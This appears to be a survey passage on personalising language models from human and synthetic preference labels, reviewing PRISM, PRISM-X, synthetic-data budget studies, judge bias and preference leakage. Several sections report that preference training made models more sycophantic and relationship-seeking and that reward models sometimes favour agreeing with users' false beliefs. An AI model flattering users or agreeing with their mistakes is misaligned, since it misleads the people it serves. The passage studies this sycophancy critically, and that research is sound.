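Nineteen comparisons are nearly enough to learn a person's preferences if people differ mainly in how long they like answers to be, but they barely improve on the pooled model if people differ in a hundred small ways. The calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that every comparison gives information about every taste and that the relevant features are already known. Several PRISM comparisons often come from one conversation, with similar responses on a single topic, so 19 of them contain less information than 19 unrelated ones.

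Simulated annotators usually resemble the first row of the table, with one strong taste each. The results of Ryan and colleagues on PRISM look more like the last row, but they are equally consistent with people having few stable personal tastes. Without repeated labels, the dataset can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

If people's individual tastes are real, a model should predict them better with more comparisons from each person. On Chatbot Arena, the accuracy of a judge with SynthesizeMe rose by about 0.8 points for each additional comparison, from 2 to 15. But at each step Ryan and colleagues dropped everyone who had made too few comparisons, so the results at higher counts come from a smaller group of heavy users, who may be easier to predict. A better test would keep the same people and vary only how many of their comparisons the model receives.

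## Human labels and labels from language models

Collecting many more comparisons from the same people is slow and expensive, so researchers often use synthetic preferences instead. The term covers three quite different practices, none of which involves a person reading the responses.

A researcher can write a rule that determines the label for every comparison. For one experiment, *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) invented users who want film reviews to be either positive or negative, or either short or long. Kim and Kim's simulated annotators also follow a rule, always preferring the response with the higher score on one quality. A language model can also act as a judge, choosing between two responses on everyone's behalf. This amounts to a single annotator, however many labels it produces. Finally, a language model can play a described person. For example, Kirk and colleagues gave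 GPT-4o the demographics and self-descriptions of PRISM participants and asked it to rank responses as they would.

| Difficulty with real annotators | Rule | Model as judge | Model playing a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contradict themselves | Gone | Smaller, especially after repeated votes | Remains where the description doesn't settle the choice |
| Their motives are unknown | Gone | Partly gone: the instructions name criteria, but the model may apply others | Partly gone: the model may misread or ignore the description |
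| Each gives few labels | Gone | Gone, but there is only one annotator | Gone |
| Each judges different prompts | Gone | Gone | Gone, unless each person gets their own questions |

Singh and colleagues measured how consistently GPT-4o chose between responses when simulating people from descriptions. With the first descriptions, its choices were about as unpredictable as a 66–34 split on every pair. The researchers then had a model pick a response at random for each undecided pair and add a detail to the description that would justify the choice. Afterwards, the choices were about as predictable as a 97–3 split. With that split, a simulated person would repeat 94% of choices, compared with 68% for the ten people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*.

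The description may also have little effect on the model's answers. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026), a study of preferences in design, found that detailed personas produced nearly the same preferences as featureless ones. Using many such personas is therefore close to using a single judge.

### What a fixed budget buys

Banerjee and colleagues tested labels from a model acting as judge, asking whether a developer with a fixed budget should spend it on human or synthetic data. They trained three base models (Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) for two tasks, helpful conversation and summarising Reddit posts. They first trained each model with supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, then with DPO on the pairs containing those responses.

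The human data for helpfulness came from HelpSteer3, Anthropic's HH dataset and Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), and that for summaries came from TL;DR. For the synthetic data, a model with 8 billion parameters wrote prompts in the voices of random personas, along with two candidate responses to each. Qwen-3-32B then voted 32 times on each pair, without adopting the personas, and the majority choice became the label.

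Banerjee and colleagues estimated that a human comparison costs $1.30 and a synthetic one costs one cent for conversations or two cents for summaries. For conversations, $100 therefore bought 76 human comparisons or about 9,800 synthetic ones. They trained models on both sources at five budgets from $100 to $1,000, and also on human data at $13,000. To evaluate the trained models, gpt-oss-20b compared their answers to 2,048 test prompts per task with reference answers.

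Models trained on synthetic data reached high win rates for $200 to $400, then levelled off or got worse as spending rose. Olmo's win rate on helpfulness fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at $1,000, while the share of its answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. At every budget where the team tried both sources, synthetic data did at least as well as any human dataset. On helpfulness, the human dataset HelpSteer3 beat the best synthetic result only at $13,000, and only for Llama and Qwen. On summarisation, no human dataset matched the best synthetic result.

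Small amounts of human data made Qwen worse at summarising. Its win rate was 41% before training, 20% after 230 human comparisons and 53% after 12,000. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a small training set damaged a skill Qwen already had. Olmo and Llama could hardly summarise before training, so a small training set could do little damage to that skill.

### Mixing the two sources

The team also tried dividing $13,000 between the sources, with 95% to 99% going to human data. Synthetic data are so cheap that when 99% of the money buys about 9,900 human comparisons, the remaining 1% buys about 12,700 synthetic conversations. The mixtures usually did worse than the better of the two sources alone. On summaries, Llama won between 52% and 56% of comparisons when trained on any of the mixtures, against 59% with human data alone and 72% with synthetic data alone.

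Pooling is a poor use of human labels if the judge is biased. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, use the human labels to measure the bias instead. Suppose people prefer A to B 40% of the time and the judge does so 70% of the time. Pooling 1,000 human labels with 10,000 from the judge gives 67%. Under the proposed method, the judge also labels the 1,000 human items. Its share for A there is 30 points higher than people's, so the method subtracts 30 points from 70% and recovers the 40%. The corrected DPO loss does the same thing:

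L = (average loss on the judge's labels) − (average, over the human items, of the loss with the judge's label minus the loss with the human label)

If the two sets of responses come from different sources, the second average also gives more weight to human items that resemble the synthetic ones. The correction adds noise, so in this example, if the judge's individual choices were unrelated to people's, the corrected estimate would be less precise than one from the human labels alone.

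On summaries, with trusted labels for a fifth of the items, the correction raised DPO's win rate from 71.8% to 74.6%, compared with 81.6% when every item had a trusted label. However, Claude Haiku 5.5 stood in for human annotators on summaries and dialogue, and a sentiment classifier did so on film reviews. Xia and colleagues also built the biases into the judges, so these experiments don't show whether the method can correct a judge's unplanned departures from human preferences.

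### Price, responses and labels

Synthetic data's advantage on helpfulness comes mostly from their lower price. The 10,000 human comparisons cost $13,000, while about as many synthetic comparisons of conversations cost $100. For Llama and Qwen, the human comparisons gave better results than synthetic data at any budget tested, even the largest, which bought nearly 100,000 comparisons. On summaries, synthetic data seem to have been better even at similar numbers of comparisons, since most of the gain came from the first $100, which bought about 5,000.

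The price of human labels is an estimate from an earlier project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000. Varying it between $1.00 and $1.60 did not change the pattern. The true price of HelpSteer3 was probably higher, because each of its comparisons combines several annotators' labels and written reasons. A higher price would strengthen the case for synthetic data.

The choice of human dataset also matters. Training on SHP made models worse in all three families. SHP's preferences are inferred from users' votes on Reddit comments, which can favour jokes or comments that many people happened to see. Filtering the data by topic and by vote margin did not help.

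SHP's failure points to a wider problem with the comparison. The human and synthetic datasets differ in their prompts and responses as well as their labels, and supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to copy the responses. Synthetic data may have done better on summaries because its candidate summaries were easier to learn from or closer to what the scoring model rewarded. Isolating the effect of the labels would require people and a model to label the same pairs.

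### When the judge and the labels share tastes

Qwen-3-32B supplied the labels, and gpt-oss-20b scored the trained models. If both models' judgements reward a feature that people don't value, training on Qwen's labels will raise the scores without making the answers better for people.

Banerjee and colleagues report that Qwen's votes on helpfulness matched the majority of its own votes on the same pair 91.9% of the time. This figure measures how consistent Qwen's votes are, not how often they agree with people. A judge that always picked the longer response would score 100%, and one that chose at random would score about 57% rather than 50%, because each vote is included in the majority it is compared with.

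Two of the researchers compared their own choices with gpt-oss-20b's on 50 items per task, and it agreed with them roughly as often as they agreed with each other. But they followed the same instructions as the judge, and they report no such check on Qwen's labels. For summaries, the instructions made it almost impossible to win without being concise. Models trained on synthetic data wrote summaries averaging 92 tokens (words or parts of words), against 213 for models trained on human data, so the instructions may have favoured the models trained on synthetic data. Brevity cannot fully explain the results, since the mixed models wrote the shortest summaries.

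*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much judges favour models trained on related data. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash each wrote answers to 30,000 prompts. The team trained one copy of Mistral-7B, a "student", on each model's answers, then had both models compare the two students. The leakage score is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the two judges' average for that student. If GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50% and the excess is 10/50, or 20%.

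| Relation between judge and source of training data | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Another model in the same series | 8.9% |
| Same developer, different series | 2.8% |
| Same model, but it only chose between responses and the student learned through DPO | 5.2% |

A judge therefore seems to pass on its preferences less through its labels than through its writing. In a later test, rewriting the answers to remove their style or formatting roughly halved the bias between GPT and Gemini. The effect also depends on the pair of judges, and was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3.

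The models that wrote, labelled and scored the data for Banerjee and colleagues are not as closely related, so this kind of leakage was probably small. But the leakage score compares one judge with another, so it cannot detect a bias that all judges share.

Several studies suggest that such tastes exist. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that automated judges from different vendors made correlated errors and agreed with each other more than with the reference labels. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) showed that such errors lead a judge to overrate weaker models, because it marks their wrong answers as right when it makes the same mistakes. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) found that two Llama judges were initially strongly biased against summaries written by people, and that fine-tuning on human data reduced this bias the most.

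*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) provides similar evidence about personalisation. Three annotators and five language models judged which facts about a user should affect the answer to a prompt. Average agreement (κ) was 0.597 between models, 0.426 between people, and 0.300 between models and people. The models marked 40–60% of the facts as relevant, while each person marked about 20%. The models that most often wrote phrases such as "Given your interest in machine learning" also tended to reward them most when judging, whereas the annotators were indifferent to them.

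The agreement figures from Banerjee and colleagues give less reason to suspect that the model judges share preferences. Measured by κ, gpt-oss-20b agreed with a second model judge about as well as it did with the two people on helpfulness, and no better than it did with either person on summaries. This is weak reassurance because there were only 50 human comparisons per task. Having people compare the trained models blind would be a better test, and 400 judgements would give a win rate with a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points.

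### A 2024 result in favour of model labels

Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar (2024), in *The Paradox of Preference*, used DPO to train Zephyr-7B twice on the same dataset, once with human labels and once with GPT-4-Turbo's. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 marks answers out of ten, the version trained on GPT-4-Turbo's labels scored 6.99 and the version trained on human labels scored 6.72. Three annotators then compared the two versions' answers to 160 prompts without knowing which version wrote which answer. The version trained on GPT-4-Turbo's labels won 63 times and lost 46 times, with 51 ties. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in eight.

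Other results in the paper cast doubt on whether the labels caused the gap. With identity preference optimisation, an alternative to DPO, human labels did better (5.48 against 5.13). Reducing β raised the score of the DPO model trained on human labels to 7.18, though the researchers did not tune the GPT-4-Turbo version. When they swapped the preferred and rejected responses in half of the pairs, which removed all information about preferences, the GPT-4-Turbo version scored 7.08 and the human one 6.70. Since the gap remained, something other than preferences must have produced it, perhaps chance variation between training runs.

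### From simulated people to real ones

Simulated people could give a model practice at adapting to different users, which a single judge cannot provide. Few-shot preference optimisation (FSPO), a method from Singh and colleagues, puts several of a user's past comparisons in the prompt. It then trains the model, with a loss like DPO's, to favour whichever response to a new question that user preferred. After training on many users, the model can adapt to a new one without further training.

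They generated over a million synthetic comparisons, including some from 1,500 simulated people with different ages, genders and locations. To vary the candidate responses, they used several models and had a model list several viewpoints on each question and write an answer from each. These steps reduced the average similarity between responses from 0.94 to 0.71. They also regenerated data when the simulated people disagreed too much, so that what the model learned about one person would help with others.

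For new simulated users, FSPO's answers beat those of the original 3-billion-parameter Llama model 82.6% of the time. A model trained on everyone's pooled preferences, without personalisation, beat the original 72.4% of the time. About two thirds of FSPO's margin above 50% could therefore be achieved without any information about the user.

Singh and colleagues then recruited 50 real people, who labelled nine pairs each and judged answers to 11 new questions. The participants preferred FSPO's answers to the original model's 68% of the time, and to those of a model trained only to imitate preferred responses 72% of the time. The researchers kept the answers similar in length, format and number of viewpoints, and avoided questions about contested values. The result is good evidence that training on synthetic preferences can produce answers real people prefer, but weaker evidence of personalisation,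 because the study left out the pooled model. Showing participants some answers personalised for somebody else would have separated the effect of personalisation from a general improvement in the answers.

Singh and colleagues also applied the method to PRISM, where it predicted 82.8% of choices correctly, compared with 61.7% for a pooled model. These data came from people, so the result does not test transfer from synthetic users. The accuracy is also surprisingly high, because even a perfect model would reach at most 80% if PRISM annotators were as inconsistent as the people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. Singh and colleagues do not say whether examples and test pairs could come from the same set of rated responses. If they could, a model given "A over B" and "B over C" could work out "A over C" without learning anything about the person's tastes.

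Zhang, Liu and August came closer to the comparison missing from the FSPO study. They took facts about real users from their past chats with language models, then had five models answer new prompts with and without the relevant facts. Three annotators rated the personalised answer no better than the generic one in 54.6% of cases. Their average rating was 3.18 on a five-point scale where 3 means no preference, while the average ratings from the five models ranged from 3.41 to 4.02. Simulated chats had also made extracting facts look easier. Annotators questioned or rejected an extra 22% of the facts when a model extracted them from real chats.

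The researchers then trained reward models on the human ratings, but the models' predictions correlated with those ratings at only about 0.3. Two annotators' ratings correlated at just 0.325, but a model could do better than that if annotators share an underlying opinion and each adds independent noise. A model that predicted the shared opinion exactly would then correlate with one annotator's ratings at √0.325, or about 0.57. The reward models fell well short of that, possibly for lack of data, since each annotator had rated only 367 combinations of an answer and a fact about the user.

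These annotators also judged answers meant for strangers, who might have liked the personal touches more or found them more intrusive. Singh and colleagues' participants judged answers meant for themselves, but the study had no pooled model for comparison. Neither study therefore shows whether people prefer answers personalised for them to answers from a model trained on everyone's preferences.

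## What people preferred after training on their own data

To find out whether people prefer a model trained on their own labels to one trained on everybody's, Kirk and colleagues invited PRISM's annotators back. In September 2025, nearly two years after giving their ratings, 530 of them from 52 countries took part in PRISM-X. They talked to four models without knowing which was which:

- The generic model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which already had Meta's own preference training.
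- The prompted model was a Llama model with a description of the participant in its instructions.
- The pooled model was the generic one after DPO on all the PRISM comparisons.
- The personalised model was the generic one after P-DPO, which also learned an embedding for each annotator.

Each participant held four conversations. Three followed PRISM's original instructions, and the fourth was about emotional wellbeing, which the training data had not covered. Participants wrote an opening prompt and picked the best of the four models' replies. They then chatted with all four side by side for at least two minutes before ranking and rating them.

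### Most of the gain came from pooled data

Each odds ratio below is the probability that participants picked a given model from a set of four, divided by the probability that they picked the generic model from the same set. Ratings range from 0 to 100.

| Model | Best first reply | Odds ratio, first reply | Odds ratio, ranked best after chatting | Rating compared with generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
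| Personalised | 31.8% | 1.46 | 1.70 | +5.8 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | 1.31 | 1.60 | +4.3 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | 0.80 | 0.80 | −3.6 |

Training on PRISM clearly helped, including in the conversations about wellbeing, but three quarters of the personalised model's gain in rating came from the pooled data. Individual data added 1.5 points (95% confidence interval about 0.1 to 2.8). In the rankings, participants placed the personalised model above the pooled one 51% of the time, which is not clearly more often than chance, and placed each of the two above the generic model 58% to 59% of the time. Their hypothetical bids for a weekly subscription were 43 cents higher for the personalised model and 33 cents higher for the pooled model than for the generic one.

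Even the 1.5 points may not come entirely from personalisation, because P-DPO differs from DPO in its loss and its extra parameters. No participant talked to a model that used a stranger's embedding, which would have kept the training method the same while changing only whose embedding was used.

We would expect a small gain from about 19 comparisons per annotator if people differ in many small ways. Kirk and colleagues suggest another reason for it: people's prompts already reveal something about them. If religious annotators ask about God more often, a pooled model can learn what they like from their questions, without an identifier. Training on the pooled PRISM data improved this Llama model, but we can't tell whether the variety of annotators was responsible without comparing it to a model trained on a narrower group's labels or a language model's labels.

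Participants wanted more personalisation than these methods gave them. 92% agreed that the description of an ideal AI they had written in 2023 still represented their preferences. After they had the chance to edit it, the share asking for personalised guidance rose from 42% to 50%. They found methods that learn from ratings or stated wishes much more acceptable (74 out of 100 on average) than methods that infer preferences from things like chat history or psychological traits (53).

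Kirk and colleagues conclude that describing the participant in the prompt made answers worse, but their results suggest that this was mainly true of the larger of the two models they prompted. They randomly gave some participants a prompted model with 8 billion parameters and others one with 70 billion, and participants rated the larger one six points lower. If the two groups were about equal in size, the smaller prompted model scored within a point of the generic model, which is the same size, and the larger model would account for nearly all of the drop in ratings. The prompts were also simple, and the researchers expect prompting to work better with frontier models.

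### Longer answers

First replies averaged 306 characters for the generic model, 355 for the two trained models and 262 for the prompted models. In a regression that also included the replies' style, each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of being picked by 1.57. The trained models' 49 extra characters over the generic model would therefore give an odds ratio of about 1.25 (1.57 to the power 0.49), which would account for most of the pooled model's odds ratio of 1.31.

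Kirk and colleagues re-estimated the effects with length as a control:

| Model | First reply | Ranked best | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 1.46 → 1.14 | 1.70 → 1.19 | +5.8 → +3.3 |
| Pooled | 1.31 → 1.02 | 1.60 → 1.19 | +4.3 → +2.5 |
| Prompted | 0.80 → 0.98 | 0.80 → 1.00 | −3.6 → −2.0 |

They argue that the personalised model's remaining lead over the generic one reflects a benefit of individual data beyond longer text, but the pooled model is the better comparison for that claim. After the control for length, the personalised and pooled models have the same odds ratio in the rankings, and their ratings differ by 0.7 points, about one standard error. The personalised model still leads only on first replies, by a ratio of 1.12. The two models' first replies were equally long, so length doesn't explain that lead, but the difference was only borderline significant to begin with.

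Controlling for length may also remove some real benefit, because an extra sentence can contain something useful. In the later measures, preference may also affect length, since people may write more to a model they like and get more text back. This problem doesn't affect the first replies. A cleaner test would compare replies of the same length from all four models.

### Agreement, warmth and detail

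GPT-5.4 scored the conversations from 1 to 10 on four traits. Compared with the generic and prompted models together, the trained models scored 0.50 points higher on sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement, flattery and avoidance of disagreement. They scored 0.63 points higher on relationship-seeking, which includes acting as a friend and claiming shared experiences. They were also more specific (+0.46) and slightly less opinionated (−0.11).

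These shifts are modest, and the personalised model's average sycophancy score was still only 3.1. The change from the generic model alone must be smaller than these figures, because the prompted models had the lowest scores on the first three traits. Repeated runs of the grader gave similar scores, but people might distinguish politeness from sycophancy differently.

Participants gave higher ratings to conversations with more of three of these traits. Multiplying each trait's change by its link with ratings gives a rough idea of what made the trained models popular:

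| Trait | Change with training | Rating points per unit | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
| Length, in hundreds of characters | +2.97 | 0.64 | 1.9 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |

The products add up to 6.0 of the 6.9 points by which the trained models outscored the other two. Sycophancy and relationship-seeking account for about a quarter of the advantage, and longer, more detailed answers account for most of the rest. The calculation treats correlations as causes, so it is only a guide. For example, a participant who was enjoying a conversation may have drawn more agreement out of the model.

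### How people who disagree can teach a model to agree

PRISM's annotators hold opposing views, and their preferences about the content of an answer may well cancel out. But someone who supports a policy and someone who opposes it can both prefer the reply that takes their own side, and then their labels consistently reward agreement with the user. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, point out that reward training can teach a model to agree with users even when the data cover both sides of an issue. More varied annotators therefore don't protect against it. This is one way to produce the model that Vishwarupe and colleagues worry about, which looks diverse across users but agrees with each one.

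Shapira and colleagues also work out when training makes the habit stronger. Let p be the starting model's chance of agreeing with a user's false belief. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over its agreeing responses, and m₀ the same average over its correcting ones. (They write β for what is 1/β here.) After training, the chance of agreeing is

p′ = p · m₁ / (p · m₁ + (1 − p) · m₀)

so agreement rises exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀. Suppose that p is 30% and that annotators favour agreement by only 52 to 48, which makes every agreeing response score 0.08 higher. With β = 1, training raises agreement to 32%. With β = 0.1, it reaches 49%. If the starting model never agrees with the false belief, however, p is zero and there is nothing to amplify.

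Real reward models favour agreeing with a mistaken user on some prompts and correcting the user on others. The researchers built prompts from factual questions, with a user who suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each prompt, they used public reward models to score 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. When the researchers sampled several replies and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others.

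### How much the labels favour agreement

Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a language model to grade agreement in three preference datasets, and the grades show how strong this lean is. The model also assessed whether the user's claim was valid, because agreeing with a true claim isn't sycophancy. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the preferred response was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one. The last row counts only agreement that the model labelled inappropriate.

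| Pairs | HH | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| All, inappropriate agreement only | +2.3 | +2.0 | +0.1 |

The lean toward agreement is larger in HH and Chatbot Arena than in Community Alignment, but much of it occurs where agreement is correct. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the evidence weakens the simple explanation that annotators reward flattery and models learn it. They add that a model trained on a dataset full of valid claims could still learn to associate agreement with reward in general.

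Chatbot Arena's +23.4 is the worrying exception. It may be imprecise, because the paper reports any category with more than 100 pairs, and 100 pairs would give a standard error of about seven points. But it fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that labels are most sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, as happens on Chatbot Arena. An annotator who shares the user's mistake will tend to prefer the reply that repeats it, and people judging replies to their own prompts always share it. PRISM's annotators also wrote their own prompts. A project could test the conjecture cheaply by asking a second group of people to label the same replies.

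Neither result shows what happens after training on these labels, because the audit examined only the labels themselves. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with GRPO, but a language model supplied the rewards. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, they wrote grading instructions and trained one copy of the model to express the value and another to express its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to express the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases and those trained to express the opposites in 36.9%, compared with 37.9% under neutral instructions. The gap between the two groups had grown from 0.3 points after ten steps, as the theory predicts. But the researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to reward agreement. When they picked 20 values at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others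 reduced it.

PRISM-X is the most direct evidence here that training on many people's labels makes a model more sycophantic, but the labels may not be the cause, because DPO also changes a model's style in ways that have little to do with anyone's preferences. Training another copy of the model on PRISM with a random half of the labels swapped would show how much of the change comes from what people preferred.

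Personal information supplied after training can also make models more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed an invented user's profile directly before a message designed to elicit inappropriate agreement. Such agreement rose by an average of 7.0 percentage points across 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had almost no effect. In PRISM-X, by contrast, the models with a profile in the prompt were the least sycophantic of the four. Its participants chose their own topics and were not trying to provoke agreement, and some asked for honesty in their profiles.

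### What an hour of testing can measure

Ratings people gave in 2023 improved a model they used in 2025, so training captured lasting preferences. A lasting preference for a model that agrees with you could still be bad for you. Kirk and colleagues cite other experiments in which sycophantic models made people less inclined to help others and repeated contact with relationship-seeking models led to emotional attachment. They acknowledge that their own study didn't measure such effects.

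Every participant used all four models within about an hour, so the design could not have traced a later change in a participant to any one model. Showing the replies side by side may also have exaggerated the appeal of length, since an adequate answer can look thin next to a longer one. Even within the hour, participants' behaviour did not closely match their stated preferences. They said they preferred the model they had written to first, or most, in only 30–39% of cases, when chance would give about 25%.

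Researchers could measure lasting benefit by giving each person one model for several weeks, then asking whether they enjoyed using it, whether its advice worked out, and whether they still check important claims elsewhere. The pooled model might do better again, because most of its estimated advantage comes from fuller and more specific answers, which could be just as useful a month later.

### GPT-4o in the participants' place

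Such trials are slow, so simulating the participants could save time. Kirk and colleagues tried this by having GPT-4o play each person in the same experiment. In one version, GPT-4o ranked the models after reading the real person's four conversations. In the other, it held its own conversations before ranking them.

Both versions came close to the overall result, with estimated strengths for the four models that correlated with the human estimates at 0.99 and 0.98. In the first version, however, the pooled model ranked above the personalised one. GPT-4o was less accurate on individual favourites. It picked the same favourite as the real participant in 40.1% of trials when it read the real conversations, and in 32.3% when it held its own conversations. Participants' own ratings and rankings gave the same favourite 68.8% of the time.

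Always naming the personalised model as the favourite, regardless of the person, would be about as accurate as the second version. The odds ratios for the rankings imply that this guess would be right in about 33% of trials. The human benchmark is somewhat inflated, though, because people rated and ranked the same conversations minutes apart, while GPT-4o judged different ones. A person who repeated all four conversations might also change favourites.

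The order in which the models appeared strongly affected GPT-4o's choices. Since the order was random, each position should have won 25% of the time.

| Who ranked the models | First position won | Last position won |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 24.1% | 28.6% |
| GPT-4o, reading real conversations | 33.8% | 15.0% |
| GPT-4o, holding its own | 44.9% | 7.2% |

Random ordering stops this bias from favouring any one model overall, but each ranking still depends heavily on position. Training on such rankings as though they were personal preferences would add a lot of noise.

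The simulated participants also raised different topics from the real ones. GPT-4o tended to choose familiar policy questions such as universal basic income and remote work, while only the real participants brought up abortion, Israel and Palestine, or events after GPT-4o's training had ended. Conversations about emotional wellbeing varied most among real participants but were very similar in the simulation. The choice of topic doesn't explain why GPT-4o missed individual favourites, because it still matched only about 32% of them when the researchers gave it each person's real opening prompt.

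As a simulated user, GPT-4o was also much more sycophantic than real participants, scoring 3.4 out of 10 against their 1.2. Sycophancy reinforced itself in conversations with real participants. A more sycophantic message from the user tended to bring a more sycophantic reply, and vice versa, but when GPT-4o played the user, a more sycophantic message tended to bring a less sycophantic reply. A developer who relied on simulated users to check for growing sycophancy in long conversations could therefore miss it.
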